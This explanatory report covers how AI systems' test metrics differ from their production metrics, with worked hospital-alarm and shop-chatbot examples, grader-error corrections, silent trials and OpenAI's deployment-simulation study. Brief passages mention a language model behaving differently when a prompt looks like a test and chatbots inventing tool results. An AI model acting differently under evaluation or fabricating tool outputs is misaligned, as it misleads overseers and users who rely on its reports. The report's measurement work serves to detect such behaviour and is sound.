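# Comparing an AI system's test results with its production results, and the risks of error propagation and feedback loops

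## What is compared and why the figures differ

Developers measure an AI system before release by running it on test data and scoring its outputs. Some measure it again in production, while it serves real users or is used to make real decisions. The two results often differ. The difference may be harmless, or it may be the first sign that the system's errors are spreading to other systems or returning to it as training data.

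The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Playbook of voluntary suggestions to accompany its *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023. In item 2.4 of the Playbook's *Measure* chapter, NIST suggests that organisations document how metrics in production differ from the same metrics in pre-deployment testing and, where they differ, "consider error propagation and feedback loop risks". The item does not define the two risks or give steps for checking them. NIST is revising the Framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording may change.

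Following the advice requires both sets of figures, but in practice measurement is often limited. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that, of 27 surveyed companies with AI products, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved the product, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

This report uses two invented systems as examples. The first is a hospital warning model that uses vital signs and laboratory results to raise an alarm for patients likely to deteriorate within a day. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of those who do not. The second is an online shop's customer-support chatbot, a language model that looks up the shop's policies, drafts replies and can issue refunds through a payment tool. The hospital eventually learns which patients deteriorated,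 so it has a label (the actual outcome) for each one. The shop has no label for most replies, so it relies on a grader, which is a person or another model that scores the replies.

### The gap

Write f for the system, x for an input, y for its label and ℓ for a loss, a number that grows with the badness of an output. Performance in the test and in production is then the same average over two different populations of cases:

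R_test(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases from the test distribution, P_test

R_prod(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases from the production distribution, P_prod

The gap is R_prod(f) − R_test(f). Since R is a loss, a positive gap means worse results in production. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, define the distance between a benchmark and its deployment the same way, with the loss held fixed. Teams estimate the gap from samples, so some of what they measure will be due to chance.

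The choice of loss affects the comparison. Suppose that 20% of the patients in the hospital's test set deteriorated, because the developers collected extra cases of this rare outcome, but only 5% deteriorate in production. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| Missed patients | 40 | 10 |
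| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of all patients judged wrongly | 12% | 10.5% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 30% |

If the loss is the share of patients judged wrongly, the gap is −1.5 percentage points, so production looks slightly better than the test by that measure. But for a nurse on the ward, the alarms have become less reliable even though the model has not changed. Two in three were right in the test, and fewer than one in three is right now.

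Each part of the formula can change between test and production, and most causes of a gap fall into one of four groups. The cases can come from a different distribution. The f that runs on the ward can differ from the f that the developers tested. The label or the loss can be defined differently. Finally, P_prod can depend on f, because people react to the system.

### Different inputs

Distribution shift means any difference between test data and production data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard division of these shifts, based on what changes and what stays the same.

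In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a model trained on data from younger patients might be used on an older population, where a given set of readings still implies the same risk.

In prevalence shift, which Butler and colleagues call label shift, the share of cases in each outcome class changes while each class looks the same as before. The table above shows this shift alone. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that helps doctors find early cancer of the oesophagus, lists biased sample selection and the season among the common causes of prevalence shift.

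Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the correct answer to a customer asking for a refund on a three-week-old purchase changes from yes to no, even if the question is worded the same. In the hospital, a new treatment protocol can change what the same readings imply about the next 24 hours.

Teams can measure some of these shifts with simple statistics. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model at the US Veterans Health Administration, measured prevalence shift as the absolute change in the outcome's frequency. For covariate shift, it took the difference in each input's frequency between the first and last years, divided it by the input's spread, and treated a result of 0.1 or more as large.

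Butler and colleagues consider shifts that combine more than one type to be more common than not in healthcare, and they warn that the same statistical pattern can have different causes that need different remedies. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and apply the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to cases that resemble the new site, but it barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

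### A different system

A test usually runs on complete, tidy records. In production, a laboratory result may still be pending when the model computes its score, and without that result it is in effect a different and worse model.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical models at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One of them, which predicts deterioration on hospital wards, is close to the running example. Its AUROC, the probability that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not, fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.78 after the first six months. Its calibration slope fell much further, from 1.01 to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predicted risks are too extreme. For this model, the decline in calibration was associated far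 more strongly with missing inputs (a standardised coefficient of −0.42) than with changes in patient demographics (−0.05). The missing data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory values and unfinished documentation. These associations come from four systems at one organisation and don't establish the cause, but they count against blaming a change in the patients first.

Whether to class a missing input under "different system" or "different inputs" is partly a matter of convention. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in what staff record, and when they record it, as a separate kind of shift. The recorded data can then show both covariate shift and concept drift even if the patients and their illnesses stay the same.

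The chatbot has more parts that can differ. The shop may have tested it with one set of instructions and released it with another, or shortened the time limit on policy searches to cut costs. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists "silent tool degradation" among seven failures it considers specific to production. If the policy search starts returning outdated pages without raising an error, the chatbot as a whole is no longer the one that passed the test, even though its language model is unchanged.

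### A different measurement

Sometimes the system performs as before, but the definition used to score it has changed. When the medical profession replaced the Sepsis-2 definition with Sepsis-3, the criteria went from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. As Butler and colleagues point out, this changed which patients are labelled as having sepsis. A model tested under the old definition and scored under the new one will show a gap even if the patients and predictions are identical.

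Differences in grading cause the same problem for language models. Trained staff might score the chatbot's test replies against the shop's written policy, while in production the shop counts the customers who click "this was helpful". A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will probably click it. Raman and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where health workers preferred the notes they had written with a language model's help, but the help did not make them better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

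Rates also need a denominator. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, production evidence can fail because the opportunities for an event to occur are undefined or not comparable. Forty complaints a week about the chatbot could be many or few, depending on the number of conversations and how easy it is to complain.

### Reactions

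People change what they do once a system is in use. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of patients who learn that a "high-risk" score brings extra follow-up care and exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview. Customers of the shop may find that mentioning a lawyer gets them a refund. Staff react too, which is the purpose of an alarm on a ward. A nurse who trusts the alarm goes to the patient, who may then not deteriorate. A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction.

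Being tested can also change behaviour, which makes the test figure unrepresentative of normal use. Nurses in a trial may respond to alarms faster than they will a year later, and a language model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test.

Several groups of causes can contribute to a measured gap at once. In a trial that Raman and colleagues re-analyse, language models working alone from complete case descriptions identified the medical condition 95% of the time. When members of the public used the same kind of system in conversation, they identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without one. The inputs differed because people leave things out, and the measurement differed because it now depended on what the person concluded. Teams can only approximately split such a gap into parts.

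### Error propagation and feedback loops

Both risks in NIST's advice concern the later effects of a system's errors. Error propagation occurs when an error in one component or step causes errors in later components, steps or systems. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data later used to train it, test it or make its decisions.

An error can propagate through the chatbot when the policy search returns a withdrawn refund policy. The language model drafts a reply that follows this policy and is therefore wrong, the payment tool issues the refund, and the shop's accounting software records it as a valid return. The search's mistake leads to three more, even though the other components worked correctly on the input they received. Repairing the search prevents new errors of this kind, but someone still has to correct the accounts.

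*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of a feedback loop involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and a model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Those patients no longer get a treatment that might have saved some of them, so their survival may get worse. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to help them, but nobody would find out. If developers then retrain the model on the hospital's records, those records will confirm the low prediction.

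Error propagation and feedback loops need different remedies. A team can trace a propagated error back to a component and fix it there. In a feedback loop, the error has entered the evidence the team would use to find it, and retraining on recent data, a common response to a gap between test and production results, can make the problem worse. Language models are subject to a similar loop called model collapse, in which repeated training on model-generated text reduces the quality or variety of their output.

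### Why the size of the gap is not a verdict

In the earlier ward example, 50 patients were deteriorating and the model raised correct alarms for 40 of them. If nurses respond to all 40 alarms and prevent half of those deteriorations, the records will show only 30 patients who deteriorated, 20 with an alarm and 10 without. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of alarms counted as correct falls from 30% to 15%. A monitoring team that looked only at these figures might withdraw the model, even though its alarms helped prevent 20 deteriorations.

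van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this. If nobody received the treatment before, and staff now give it to patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a fall in AUROC after release means that the model did good. If everybody received the treatment before, the same fall means that it did harm. The proof covers a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Real wards are messier, but that hardly rescues the idea that one can read benefit or harm off the accuracy figures alone.

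Figures that stay steady between testing and production are no more reliable. In an example from the same paper, a cancer centre that used to give all its end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy decides to give it only to those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre no longer treats them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner than before. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model discriminates as well as it did before.

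*TRIAGE* warns that stable overall results can conceal drift within a subgroup. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 50 deteriorating patients are on medical wards and 10 are on surgical wards, and the model caught 80% of each group in the test. In production it catches 36 of the 40 and 4 of the 10. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but on the surgical wards it has halved to 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after release has been useless for decisions. If the hospital's model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, and 30% of them still deteriorate once nurses can see the alarms, the alarms have made no difference to how that group fares.

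## Setting up a fair comparison

A gap is informative only if both figures measure the same thing. The safest time to define the measurement is before release, when nobody knows which definition will flatter the system. NIST suggests setting acceptable limits for performance and recording how the team chose its metrics, including any it considered and did not use. A plan for the two example systems might fix seven things:

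| What to fix | Hospital warning model | Shop chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity and specificity | Share of replies that follow the shop's policy |
| Unit of analysis | One patient, however often the model scores them | One reply |
| Decision threshold | The risk score that triggers an alarm | The grade below which a reply counts as wrong |
| Population | All adult inpatients outside intensive care | All conversations, including abandoned ones |
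| Time window | Deterioration within 24 hours, over whole months | Four full weeks |
| Grader version | Not needed, but the definition of deterioration is fixed | One named model with one set of instructions |
| Difference that counts | 5 points of sensitivity | 2 points |

The plan should also identify the system. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends keeping versioned copies of the test cases, prompts and model identifiers, along with a human-reviewed sample, and running the same checks on production outputs as before release. Prompts should be versioned because small edits can have large effects. In one of Commey's experiments, a small language model answered questions from supplied documents. Adding generic rules to the prompt cut the number of cases it passed from 26 to 9 out of 30.

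### Metric and unit of analysis

The choice of metric can create a gap on its own. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all 16 times correctly if it tried each variant in a family four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. They scored 100% if one correct answer out of 16 was enough.

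All of these figures come from the same set of answers. The strict measure also widens the gaps between models: Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Single-try accuracy isn't enough to calculate consistency, which also depends on how the errors cluster. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that because many of their errors fell on the same few questions. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

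The shop would create a similar gap if it scored single replies in the test and whole conversations in production. If 98% of replies were correct and errors were independent, only about 90% of five-reply conversations would be free of mistakes.

The metric also needs a rule for missing answers. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The hospital similarly has to decide how to count patients whose records are too incomplete for the model to score.

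The unit of analysis affects both the result and its uncertainty. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct an example with 700 data segments from ten people. The classifier gets 86% of segments right, but its average accuracy per person is 69%, because three people with many segments dominate the total. Treating the segments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 88% for the 86% figure. But segments from one person resemble each other, and resampling whole people to account for this widens the interval to 68% to 92%. A hospital model that scores every patient hourly will produce thousands of scores from a few hundred patients, so resampling whole patients is the right way to calculate its confidence intervals.

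### Decision threshold

A model like the hospital's produces a risk score, and someone chooses the threshold score at which the alarm sounds. Baygin and colleagues applied five common rules for choosing a threshold to one set of scores. Depending on the rule, sensitivity ranged from 78% to 95%, and the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 70% down to 35%.

If nurses complain about false alarms and the hospital raises the alarm threshold, measured sensitivity will fall even though the model is the same. If the developers kept the test scores, they can easily correct for this by applying the new threshold to those scores and comparing test and production results at the same threshold. They should choose thresholds on separate data, since a threshold tuned on the test set will make the test result look too good.

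### Population and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients who deteriorate. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on it directly:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The hospital's precision falls from 67% to 30% when prevalence drops from 20% to 5%. Precision is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) at the higher prevalence and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) at the lower one.

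An alarm is eight times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of deterioration by eight. In the test, the odds were 1 to 4 before an alarm and 2 to 1 after it. In production, they are 1 to 19 before an alarm and only 8 to 19 after it. The alarm is as informative as it was in the test, but the odds after it are lower because a smaller share of patients deteriorate in production.

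Other metrics respond differently to the same change:

| Metric | 20% deteriorate | 5% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy (the mean of those two) | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| Share of patients without an alarm who stay well | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |
| F1 score (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0.73 | 0.43 |
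| Matthews correlation (between predictions and outcomes) | 0.66 | 0.45 |

AUROC also stays the same when only prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues list average precision, the Brier score and expected calibration error among the metrics that do change. The last two measure the quality of predicted probabilities.

A team can still compare precision if it first recalculates the test figure for the production prevalence. For medical imaging, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends estimating the prevalence where the system will run and using that estimate to set up the validation metric. The hospital should compare its production precision with the recalculated 30%, not the original 67%.

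This arithmetic assumes that the patients within each outcome group look the same in both settings. That holds in the hospital example because the developers reached 20% by adding extra cases of deterioration. The assumption is less safe when the difference in prevalence comes from differences in the patients themselves. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that the direction of causation affects which performance measures change. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms that the model reads. If the disease becomes rarer but causes the same symptoms, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and calibration changes. In prognosis, the model predicts a future outcome from the patient's present state. If the mix of patients changes, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its sensitivity and specificity can change.

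The hospital's model is prognostic, so a move to wards with milder cases could reduce its sensitivity while its risk estimates remain accurate. Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration, so this is fairly weak evidence, but it is still a good reason to record calibration alongside sensitivity and specificity.

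### Time window

Whether the hospital labels a patient as having deteriorated depends on how long it waits. If the test counted deterioration within 24 hours and the production team counts it within 48, more alarms will count as correct, and more patients without an alarm will count as missed. A report that includes this morning's patients will also label some of them as stable only because they have not deteriorated yet. The team should leave out anyone whose 24 hours have not passed.

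A test set drawn from a full year averages over seasonal differences, so production results from January should be compared with test results from January if there are enough cases.

### Grader version

When a language model does the grading, replacing it can change the scores even if the work being graded stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay grading, and all five changed how severely the model marked, though not always in the same direction. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), one version of Claude Opus recommended accepting 95% of a set of papers, while another, given the same instructions, recommended accepting 21% of them.

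Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, recommend different remedies depending on how a new grader changes the scores. If all scores have moved together, the team can adjust for the shift. If the new grader ranks outputs in a different order, no adjustment will recover the old ranking and the team has to regrade. If the new grader gives almost everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. That happened when Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 to grade research proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader with about 200 gradings of known examples before any switch.

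The simplest way to compare test and production results is to keep using the grader used in testing. If the provider withdraws it, the team can regrade the stored test outputs with the new grader. Neither step corrects for a grader that is biased towards one version of the chatbot.

### Grader error

Even a fixed grader makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its chatbot promises a refund that the policy forbids. The rate that a grader reports is

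observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good replies that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 0.1% of replies are bad, and a grader catches 90% of bad replies with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 500 of the 99,900 good ones. The observed rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged replies are bad. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in real data, where a classifier flagged 26 of 1,000 job advertisements as offering remote work. Nine of those 26 did not offer it, even though the false-positive rate was only 0.9%.

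Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the shop, this is (0.59% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a related method on UK police incident logs. A language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs, but adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

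The shop's corrected figure is more fragile than it looks because it depends on a small difference between two similar numbers. If staff measured the false-positive rate by checking 1,000 good replies, and the grader had flagged five of them, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The corrected rate of forbidden refunds would be 0.4% at the low end of that interval and negative, which is impossible, at the high end. For rare failures, it is usually better to have a person read the flagged replies and to estimate separately how many failures the grader misses.

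The correction is also unstable when the grader is poor. The denominator is Youden's J, the grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². At a J of 0.2, the correction makes any error in the observed rate five times as large.

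Fiedler also shows that measuring the grader's error rates once and reusing them can mislead a team. In a test on biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the grader was much worse at judging the better model's answers (a J of 0.09 against 0.38). The raw grades put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A team takes the same risk when it measures its grader on tidy test replies and applies the result to messy production conversations.

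An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which starts with the grader's average over all cases and adjusts it by the average difference between human labels and grades in a labelled sample. Fiedler found a tuned version more stable when J is low, though it still overstated the better model's lead on the biology questions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer the older correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the cases being scored, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

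Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different assumptions about what stays constant. The true rate and the grader's error rates could each change between test and production. Labelling a fresh random sample from each removes most of the disagreement and is worth the effort.

Once the shop has those labels, it may not need the grader for this purpose. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity improves on using the same number of human labels directly only if the chatbot's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. Most released chatbots are probably above that range. None of the seven graders they tested on human preference votes met the formula's condition, although one did on an easier benchmark. Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to them.

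No correction can fix the results of a grader that never flags the failure being measured. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch. Human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The gate responded only to crashes and a few hard rules. A language model had been noting suspected faults, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate.

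### The difference that counts and the sample it needs

The smallest difference worth acting on determines how many cases the team has to label. For a proportion p, a 95% margin of error of ±h needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

independent cases. For an accuracy of around 90% and a margin of 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 860. By comparison, Commey suggests a minimum of 100 test cases for an early-stage application, which gives a margin of about 6 points. That is enough to catch a badly broken prompt but not to measure a small gap.

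The gap between the test and production figures is less certain than either figure, because both contain sampling error. With 860 cases on each side, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%, the shop would need about 3,800 labelled replies on each side. This assumes the shop checks only once, because repeated checks produce more false alarms.

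Only patients who deteriorate count towards the sample size for sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 250 of these patients. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the hospital must follow about 4,900 patients to find enough of them.

Detecting rare failures requires far larger samples. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a team needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in n cases is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. If one failure turns up, the team needs about 47,000 cases. These numbers assume that the team notices every failure. With a grader that catches 90% of failures, the team needs about 33,000 failure-free cases instead of 30,000. If the grader also has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, someone would have to read more than 160 false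 alarms to confirm that it flagged no real failures.

Some recent work tries to measure rare failures with fewer labels. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a failure artificially more common, labels 1,024 outputs, and uses them to estimate the failure rate in normal use. Labelling the same number of ordinary outputs would have found no failures for most of the behaviours it studied. The method is least reliable when a failure can take many forms. The estimate can be far too low if the amplified sample misses the forms that occur in normal use, and a single rare example can make it far too high.

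## Forecasting production behaviour before release

Once a team has decided what it will measure, it can try to forecast the production figure before anyone relies on the system. The hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model works on live inputs while nobody sees or acts on its outputs. The shop can replay recorded customer conversations to the new chatbot and score what it does. Both methods use real production inputs, so they avoid much of the difference between tidy test data and live data.

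### Running a silent trial

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe software built at Stanford for running clinical models on live hospital records, silently if the team wishes. Applied to the hospital warning model, a trial of this kind would go as follows:

1. The developers lock the model and its threshold, so that the trial measures the version they intend to release.
2. They choose what triggers a prediction. For the warning model this could be a timer that runs every hour for every patient on the wards. The trigger determines which patients the model scores, so it has to match the population in the test.
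3. At each trigger, the software collects whatever the live record contains at that moment, computes a risk score, and stores the score with the inputs and the time. No alarm reaches the nurses.
4. After 24 hours, a second program looks up whether the patient deteriorated and attaches that label to the stored score.
5. The team calculates the metrics in its plan and compares them with the test results.

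The trial shows how the model performs while some laboratory results are still pending. It can also reveal mistakes in how the developers chose their test patients. They may have excluded some patients for reasons that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction, but a live trial includes those patients.

The team should record more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also checking calibration, subgroup results, missing data, delays, and how often patients fall outside the groups the model supports.

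The trial has to run long enough to collect enough outcomes. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper on a kidney-imaging model, lists sufficient patient numbers among the conditions for success. If the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 50 of them deteriorate, it needs five months to collect the 250 deteriorating patients that give a 5-point margin of error on sensitivity. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a recent six-month trial at a children's hospital, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The researchers hid each prediction from the clinicians and later compared it with the actual stay.

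Nobody responds to the alarms during the trial, so they cannot prevent the outcomes the model predicts. This avoids the distortion that made a useful model's sensitivity appear to fall from 80% to 67%. But nurses don't see the correct alarms either, about 40 per 1,000 patients for this model, which is a reason not to run the trial for longer than the measurement needs.

A silent trial also provides no direct evidence about how staff will use the system, so the hospital will not learn from its trial whether nurses answer the alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that silent use of software that reads tissue samples can measure its accuracy, reliability and speed on incoming cases, but cannot establish that it reduces the pathologists' workload.

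There is no agreed standard for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier review that found wide variation in how researchers define and report them, and no formal guidance for healthcare. Readers of a silent-trial result should therefore check whether the developers changed the model during the trial and whether any staff could see its outputs.

### What happens to accuracy on live data

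Corbin and colleagues tested their software with 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. Such models are meant to discourage tests whose results are easy to guess. The researchers trained and tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, then ran them silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Each time a clinician signed an order for one of the tests, the relevant model made a prediction that nobody saw.

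All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data, with falls ranging from 1 point for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) to 8 points for sodium (0.79 to 0.71) and a median of 5 points. Some of this could be chance, but for six of the models the 95% confidence intervals for past and live data did not overlap. Abnormal sodium results were more common in the live data than in the past data (17% against 12%), but prevalence alone does not affect AUROC.

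Corbin and colleagues give three possible reasons for the falls:

- The patients or their care may have changed since the training data.
- Some inputs that looked available in the research database may not have been available at the moment of prediction. For example, a database may date a diagnosis to Monday even though staff entered it on Wednesday.
- The research database and the live record store the same information differently, and the translation between them was imperfect.

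They did not work out how much each reason contributed, but they found that the models performed better when more inputs were available. The five-week winter trial may also differ from the seven years of past orders because of the season. The researchers recommend basing the final decision to release a clinical model on silent-trial figures where possible. This is sound advice. Cloud computing for their whole trial cost less than $300, although building and running the system also required engineers and data scientists.

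A more recent study had a similar result, but the comparison is harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) followed a model at the University of California, Los Angeles, that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after surgery. The original version had an AUROC of 0.925 on past data, while the version that ran on live data from May 2021 to December 2023 had one of 0.870.

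The two figures come from different models and different patients. The original used 58 inputs, but each one had to be connected to a live data system with limited capacity, so the live version used 32. The team mostly dropped timestamps that had little effect on the predictions. It also dropped the procedure code, which a live model could never have used because staff did not record it until after the operation.

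The original test covered inpatients and outpatients at two hospitals and six outpatient surgery centres. The live version covered only adult inpatients at the larger hospital, which treats sicker patients, and the analysis counted only each patient's first operation. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the changes in the model and the patients, and think the smaller set of inputs was probably the main cause. The narrower population probably contributed too. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so ranking them below a critically ill inpatient is easy and raises a model's score. Removing them leaves only the harder comparisons. A team can separate the two effects by running the reduced model on the original test patients.

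The trial was also not silent throughout, because from March 2022 anaesthetists could see a list of patients with high scores. This probably had little effect on the results, since those who answered a voluntary survey reported acting in only 35 of 260 cases and the death rate did not change significantly.

Most of the model's alarms were false, even though its AUROC was respectable. At the threshold used for the analysis, it flagged 85% of the patients who died, but only about one in 17 flagged patients died. A hospital that forecasts only AUROC before release would not learn that most alarms will be false.

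### Replaying recorded conversations

A silent trial is less suitable for a chatbot. If the shop ran a new version silently beside the old one, the customer would see and answer only the old version's replies, so after one turn the new version would be following a conversation that its own replies had not affected. Replay has the same limit, but it uses stored conversations, so the shop doesn't have to wait for new ones.

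Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tested replay at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
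2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search the new replies, using an automated audit, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the grading instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

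In this notation, X is the new model, Y is the current one, and c is a category of misbehaviour. The forecast r_c(X → Y) is the rate of c when X responds to prefixes of conversations with Y. The target r_c(X) is the rate of c when X is in production.

Even with frozen graders, the forecast and the production rate both include the grader's mistakes, so they can match while both are wrong. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag about 10 in 100,000 replies for a behaviour that never occurred, and many of the rates in the study are around that level.

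The hospital could also use replay. If it stores the inputs exactly as the live system received them, with missing values left missing, it can run a new version of the model on them and compare the predictions with the known outcomes. However, any outcomes recorded after an earlier model went live will also reflect how nurses responded to that model's alarms.

### How accurate the forecasts were

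The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying information. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and API requests, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The team registered its hypotheses before release. It revised the forecasts after release, when it improved the replay system, but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

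The researchers compared replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These prompts are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered 27 changes in rate, one for each of nine kinds of harmful content in each of three releases. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

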